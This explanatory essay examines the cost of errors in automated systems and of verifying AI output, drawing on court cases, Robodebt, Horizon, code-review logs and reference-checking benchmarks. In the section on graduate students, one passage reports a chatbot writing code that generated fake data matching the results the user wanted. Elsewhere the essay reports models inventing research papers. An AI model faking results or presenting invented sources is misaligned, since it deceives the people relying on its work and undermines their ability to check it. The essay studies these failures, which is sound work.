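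There is no evidence that a language model produced the wrong answer in Moffatt v. Air Canada, although commentators often cite the case as an example of hallucination. The conversation took place in the month that ChatGPT was released, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. An employee could have typed the wrong policy into a scripted reply, and Moffatt would have lost the same sum.

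### Harm to patients

Medical cases are harder to interpret because doctors rarely have a record of what the software told the patient. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later hallucinated.

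His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He spent three weeks in hospital before recovering. The doctors worked out the cause from blood tests and, once he had improved, from his own account.

They never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer may have been correct for a use he did not have in mind. The case shows that such advice can contribute to a serious injury, but not how often that happens.

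Epic, which makes hospital record systems, sold hospitals a model it had fitted to patient data to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert level they examined, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed.

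In search terms, the sepsis alert system had a recall of 33 percent and a precision of 12 percent. It would have raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, and doctors would have had to look into about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. Although it is a learned system, the cases it missed are the kind of error typical of Boolean search, because doctors see no alert for a missed patient, just as they see none for a healthy one.

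Doctors recognise many cases of sepsis without help, so a missed alert does not necessarily mean a missed diagnosis. The study did not measure how many patients were harmed because someone relied on the absence of an alert. It did find that the alerts added little, since the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

### A total for the whole world

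Articles about AI often state that hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion worldwide in 2024. The number appears to come from AllAboutAI, a website that reviews AI products, although some articles credit the consultancy McKinsey. No published data or calculation seems to support it. It is about 59,000 times the total sanctions that LawDistrict recorded in American courts. Court sanctions are a tiny part of the cost, so the comparison doesn't disprove the figure, but it gives an idea of how much of the total would have to come from undocumented losses.

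No worldwide total of these losses has a sound basis yet, because calculating one would require knowing how many wrong outputs people acted on and how much each mistake cost them. The court record supplies neither number, and most companies have no reason to publish theirs.

### Robodebt

The largest well-documented losses from wrongly trusted software came from systems that did not learn from data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, used a simple rule to look for overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The program typically divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

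Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in all. She then loses her job and correctly receives $500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If each dollar above $100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, her entitlement appears to be

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 a fortnight

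The program calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, when she actually owes nothing. These benefit rates are invented, but Robodebt made the same mistake.

People who received such a demand had to prove it wrong, often by finding payslips several years old. The letters did not clearly explain the averaging, but some people worked it out and appealed. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a decision would have been public and binding, and it kept the scheme running. It conceded the point only in 2019, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato. Six years later, Deloitte attributed its invented quotation to the ruling in her case.

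A class action later established that the government had demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid or cancelled the debts and added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers therefore bore most of the financial cost. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and heard from families who linked suicides to the demands.

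### Horizon

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in 1999. Independent managers called subpostmasters ran most branches, and their contracts generally made them responsible for any shortfall. In a fault discovered in 2015, the screen froze while a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. She pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which made her accounts appear £24,000 short.

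Someone with Fujitsu's records could explain such an error, but subpostmasters saw only the shortfall. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which defendants could not see. Its staff could also change branch accounts remotely, although the Post Office denied this for years.

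Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £25,000. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him. More than 900 people across the UK were convicted in criminal cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison.

In 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office*, a group action by 555 claimants, that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the cost of bringing the case. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024. By mid-2025, public compensation had passed £1 billion. The official inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

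### How much of the harm came from learning

Robodebt and Horizon both followed instructions that people had written, so machine learning caused none of the harm. Both produced figures that looked like facts. The table compares them with two of the disputes described above.

| Case | Learned system? | How could the person who suffered the loss check the output? | Who had to prove the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
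| Flycatcher | Yes | The client relied on its lawyer, who could have looked up each case | The other side's lawyers and the court |
| Air Canada | Not known | By opening the linked page | The passenger |
| Robodebt | No | By finding old payslips and working out the rule | The person sent the demand |
| Horizon | No | Hardly at all without Fujitsu's records | In practice, the subpostmaster |

The error in the Flycatcher case depended on a learned system, because a Boolean search could not have invented 14 cases. Anyone with access to a law library could have exposed them, and another lawyer did so in two days. Horizon's false shortfalls persisted for more than 15 years. The harm grew so large because the Post Office had the power to act on Horizon's figures, while the people it accused could not see the evidence against them.

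Being able to inspect the rule is not always enough. Some of Robodebt's victims understood what the program had done to them, and a tribunal agreed with them, yet the demands continued. They needed a ruling that applied to everyone, and the government avoided one for more than two years. Access to the error logs would probably have helped subpostmasters much more, because many of them did not know where the missing money was supposed to have gone.

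These four cases were chosen for their prominence, so they can't show which kind of system causes more harm per use. Robodebt and Horizon were large partly because governments and courts gave their outputs legal force. One bad rule also produced the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, whereas a chatbot's errors tend to vary from one conversation to the next.

That uniformity made Robodebt easier to correct. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for the debts based on it and refund them together. If a learned model had set those debts by weighing hundreds of details about each person, there might have been no single faulty step to find, and officials might have had to reassess each person individually.

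## Who does the checking, and what it costs

Courts and inquiries record errors that people acted on, but not those that someone caught by checking the output first. Computer logs can measure how much people check, which can differ widely from what they report in interviews. In the medical experiment, participants said they had read linked sources far more often than they actually opened them.

### A company that doubled its output

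Software companies keep some of the most detailed logs. A developer proposes a change to a program by submitting a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads and approves before anyone merges it. The log records who reviewed each request, when, and whether they commented.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company and the 196,212 pull requests they submitted between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI coding tools that the company paid for without limit. By the end of the study, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

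| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers handled most of the extra pull requests by approving them without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

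The number of pull requests without human review rose by a larger factor than the percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were 310 by April 2026. The share without human review rose from 11 to 32 percent, so for each of those original 100, the number without review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

There is no clear sign that this let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by 6 percentage points. Because volume also grew, about five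 times as many pull requests did not merge, and people had reviewed some of those too.

AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size in the same month. That figure includes time waiting in a queue, so it doesn't mean reviewers worked 20 percent longer. The developers may also have used AI for harder changes.

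### Time saved and time spent checking

The doubling in pull requests overstates AI's contribution, because other things changed at the company during those months. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes among coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain, and their estimates of the average increase after a developer started using AI range from 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method.

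Even so, checking would have to become much slower to cancel a gain like this. As an invented example, suppose a change takes 10 hours to write and 2 hours to review. A developer who produces 1.46 times as many changes in the same time spends about 6.8 hours on each and saves 3.2. Reviewing would have to take more than 5.2 hours before the company lost time overall. If it doubled to 4 hours, the company would still save about 1.2 hours per change, but reviewers would do the extra work while the developers writing the changes saved time.

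Other studies that He and colleagues cite also favour AI. In randomised trials, developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with it. A study of 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, which sells the Copilot tool they used, found that they submitted about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when they used it most, although they may have used it most when they had the most code to write. Another experiment found that AI-assisted code was no harder for someone else to modify later.

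The best-known contrary result comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison, it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. A participant reports on the blog domenic.me that the study covered 246 tasks and that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from roughly 2 to 40 percent longer.

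Task time is a better measure here than a count of pull requests because it includes the time developers spend prompting the AI and correcting what it writes. The developers in the trial substantially overestimated how much AI would speed them up, which is a reason to distrust people's own estimates of time saved.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but it considers the data unreliable (METR, 2026). A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate the gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI made developers 6 percent faster overall, and 12 percent faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. METR believes that developers gained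 more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it describes its data as "very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

The age of the code may explain part of the disagreement. At the company, adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in codebases created since 2022. In older codebases, the estimated increase was 12 percent, which could be due to chance. The developers in METR's study worked on established projects they already knew well, where an AI tool is less useful and its mistakes may be harder to spot.

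On balance, the evidence suggests that AI now saves many developers more time than they spend checking its output, at least on newer code. The evidence that their employers also save time is weaker, because the company's logs do not record how many hours reviewers worked.

### What users say about checking

People who use language models for research describe checking as a routine part of the job. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university in 2025, 35 of whom used language models. Thirty-one described checking answers against another kind of source, and 12 described comparing answers from several models. The researchers conclude that verification is "a condition of use".

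One doctoral student spent two hours trying to get a chatbot to reorganise some data, gave up, and learned how to do it from documentation and videos in 30 minutes. Soon afterwards, the student noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The chatbot had written a function that generated false data matching the results the student was hoping to see, so checking whether the graph looked plausible would not have exposed the error.

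Another student stopped using language models to find research papers because they kept returning invented ones. The student said that having to sort real papers from invented ones meant it would "take me as much time or more to find the actual, correct information". A tool saves no time if checking its answers takes as long as doing the research by hand.

That student kept using language models for other tasks, as was typical. Twenty-two students had stopped using them for particular tasks, but only one avoided them altogether. Twenty-nine cited efficiency as a reason for using them, so most evidently believed they were saving time overall. These figures count students who mentioned a habit or a belief, so they don't show how often anyone checked or whether the time savings were real.

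### When someone else has to check

The student who gave up on finding papers this way had spent their own time on the checks. If a user skips the check, someone who never used the tool may have to do it, like the lawyers who exposed the false citations in the Flycatcher case.

Open-source software depends on maintainers, often volunteers, who decide whether to accept changes from strangers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5 percent of the pull requests people made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most of the pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Faults in the unreviewed code may appear later.

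Other studies suggest that AI-written changes do take up maintainers' attention. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) examined five AI agents, programs that can write a whole pull request. The agents' requests were merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments than human requests did. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports that projects merge AI-generated requests less often than human ones. Both findings can be true because time to merge is measured only for requests that are merged. Maintainers can also spend time on requests that are rejected and add nothing to the project.

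*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. This suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of the gap, rather than AI users in general.

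Academic referees face a similar problem with references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes an audit of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found that 53 of them, or 1.1 percent, had passed peer review with fabricated citations.

Referees understandably don't look up every reference. If a paper has 40 references and each takes two minutes to find, checking them all takes 80 minutes. For 4,841 papers, this comes to about 6,500 hours, or more than 120 hours for each of the 53 papers. The authors could have checked their own references in 80 minutes per paper.

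### How software looks up a citation

A rule-based program can do this kind of lookup automatically. An academic reference normally gives a title, authors, a year and a venue, meaning the journal or conference. Many also have a DOI, a permanent number that identifies one publication. The program can test these in turn:

1. Look up the DOI and see whether it leads to a record.
2. Search several bibliographic databases for the title.
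3. Compare the authors, venue and year in the record with those in the reference.
4. Check whether the databases agree with one another.

Kim and colleagues give the example of a reference to "Attention Is All You Want". The real paper is called "Attention Is All You Need". If the DOI, authors and venue are correct, a program that checks only the DOI will accept the reference. A program that also compares titles will reject it, and the user can see which word was wrong.

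The program doesn't read the works it checks, so it can confirm that a work exists but not that it supports a claim. It would have passed *People v. Lopez*, which Lexis+ AI cited in an answer. The case is real, but it overruled the rule given in that answer.

A failed lookup is also hard to interpret, because no database contains everything. Kim and colleagues looked up the same references in three databases and compared three rules for deciding which ones to flag as false:

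| Flag a reference if it is missing from | False references caught | Real references flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three databases | 84% | 73% |
| At least two of the three | 42% | 20% |
| All three | 25% | 5% |

A librarian has the same difficulty when a reader asks for an article that a chatbot invented. The article's absence from one catalogue proves little, so the librarian has to search several before telling the reader that it probably doesn't exist.

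The strictest rule misses most false references because many of them pair a real title with the wrong authors or venue. The researchers' own program, bibtex-updater, also compares those details. It caught 82 percent of false references and flagged 5 percent of real ones.

### False alarms cost more than software

HALLMARK is a test for programs that check references. It contains 2,526 references, of which 1,490 are false in one of 14 ways. The researchers made most of the false ones for the test, either by altering real references or by inventing new ones. Kim and colleagues compared simple lookups, language models that judged references from memory, and language models that could also search databases.

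How useful a checker is depends on how rare false references are. If b is the share of references that are false,

share of flags that are right = (b × share of false ones caught) / (b × share of false ones caught + (1 − b) × share of real ones flagged)

Kim and colleagues take 2 percent as a realistic share of false references (b). Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6 percent of false references and flagged 15.4 percent of real ones. At those rates, among 1,000 references it would catch 18 of the 20 false ones and flag 151 of the 980 real ones, so about one flag in nine would be right.

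The next table applies their results to 1,000 references. The last column assumes that a person takes five minutes to investigate each flag and earns $60 an hour.

| Checker | False references caught, out of 20 | Real references flagged, out of 980 | Estimated software price | Cost of investigating flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 4 | 42 | $0 | $230 |
| bibtex-updater | 16 | 50 | About $0 | $330 |
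| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | At least $3.30 | $290 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | $5.00 | $850 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | $1.55 | $2,100 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | $5.61 | $2,440 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | $0.25 | $3,530 |

Investigating all 1,000 references by hand would cost $5,000 at the same rate, so every checker reduces the work. The price of the software hardly matters compared with the cost of the human work that remains. DeepSeek-V3.2 is $4.75 cheaper than Claude Opus 4.7 but creates about $2,700 more work for people. The cheapest checkers to operate are not always the best, because they miss more false references. DOI lookup, for example, misses 16 of the 20.

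Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more false references, but it still flagged almost half of the real ones. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, which is the least accurate rule in the earlier table.

Combining the two kinds of system worked much better. Bibtex-updater settled 882 of 1,119 references by itself and passed the other 237 to a language model that could search. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the combination caught 99 percent of the false references and flagged fewer than 4 percent of the real ones. Because the rule-based program handled the clear cases, the model had fewer chances to raise false alarms.

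Those figures probably overstate how well bibtex-updater and the combination perform, because the researchers developed the program and the test together. The language models' results also varied with the prompt, the references and the date of the test. The share of real references that a model flagged changed by 10 to 37 percentage points with the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.1 flagged 41 percent of real references in the main test but 76 percent of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent to be in its training text. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7 percent of real references in May 2026 and 15 percent in September, although the model's name had not changed.

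The assumed error rate may also be too high for a conference like NeurIPS. If only 1.1 percent of papers contain a fabricated citation, the share of fabricated citations must be far lower, unless GPTZero missed most of them. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, only about one in 35 of Claude's flags would be right. HALLMARK also counts real works cited with the wrong details, which are likely to be more common than fabricated citations. Conferences disagree on whether these mistakes should count as hallucinations.

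That disagreement matters because a flag is an accusation against a named author. In 2026 ICLR, another machine learning conference, used an automated checker and rejected papers without full review if they had confirmed hallucinations. ICLR reported that the checker had a significant rate of false alarms. An author who copied the wrong year from a website would have good reason to want a person to check the flag before the conference rejected the paper.

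### Letting AI read the evidence

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a system that can read. Companies already use AI to check code, as the 84 percent of pull requests with AI review shows, but it is hard to tell how good those reviews are. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that, at any given time, pull requests written by bots were 21.5 percent less likely to merge if GitHub's Copilot had reviewed them. The merge rate alone doesn't show whether Copilot found real faults in the bots' work or maintainers simply distrust bots.

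In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of having an AI agent check an article. They asked seven language models to write false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the claims by searching the web.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Checking cost as a multiple of writing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 cents | 21.60 cents | 169 |
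| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 cents | 20.67 cents | 147 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 cents | 15.48 cents | 3.6 |
| Average for all seven | 1.45 cents | 17.86 cents | 12.4 |

The multiples vary so much mainly because the cost of writing varies. Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written it, and web searches made up about two-thirds of that. The writing costs come from the companies' billing data, but the checking costs are estimates based on the number of searches and the length of the agent's transcript.

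For someone using AI to write an honest article, the relevant comparison is between the cost of checking it and the cost of writing it by hand, which would be far more than the fraction of a cent spent generating it. A high multiple therefore doesn't make using AI a waste of money. The multiple matters when one person generates the article and another has to check it. Someone who spent $10 generating false articles with Grok-4.1-Fast could leave a newspaper or a social media company with about $1,700 in checking costs.

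In absolute terms, 18 cents is very little. At $60 an hour, it would pay for about 11 seconds of a person's time, barely enough to read the headline and opening sentence. An AI agent that could check articles reliably would remove most of the cost of verification.

The results give some reason to doubt that it can. When the models rewrote real news stories to make them misleading, the agent found support for as many as 83 percent of the claims, depending on how the researchers had prompted the models, compared with about 96 percent for the original stories. A misleading article can therefore consist largely of claims that pass individual checks. The agent could also search only public web pages, so a person would still have to investigate claims that depended on unpublished data or an expert's judgement.
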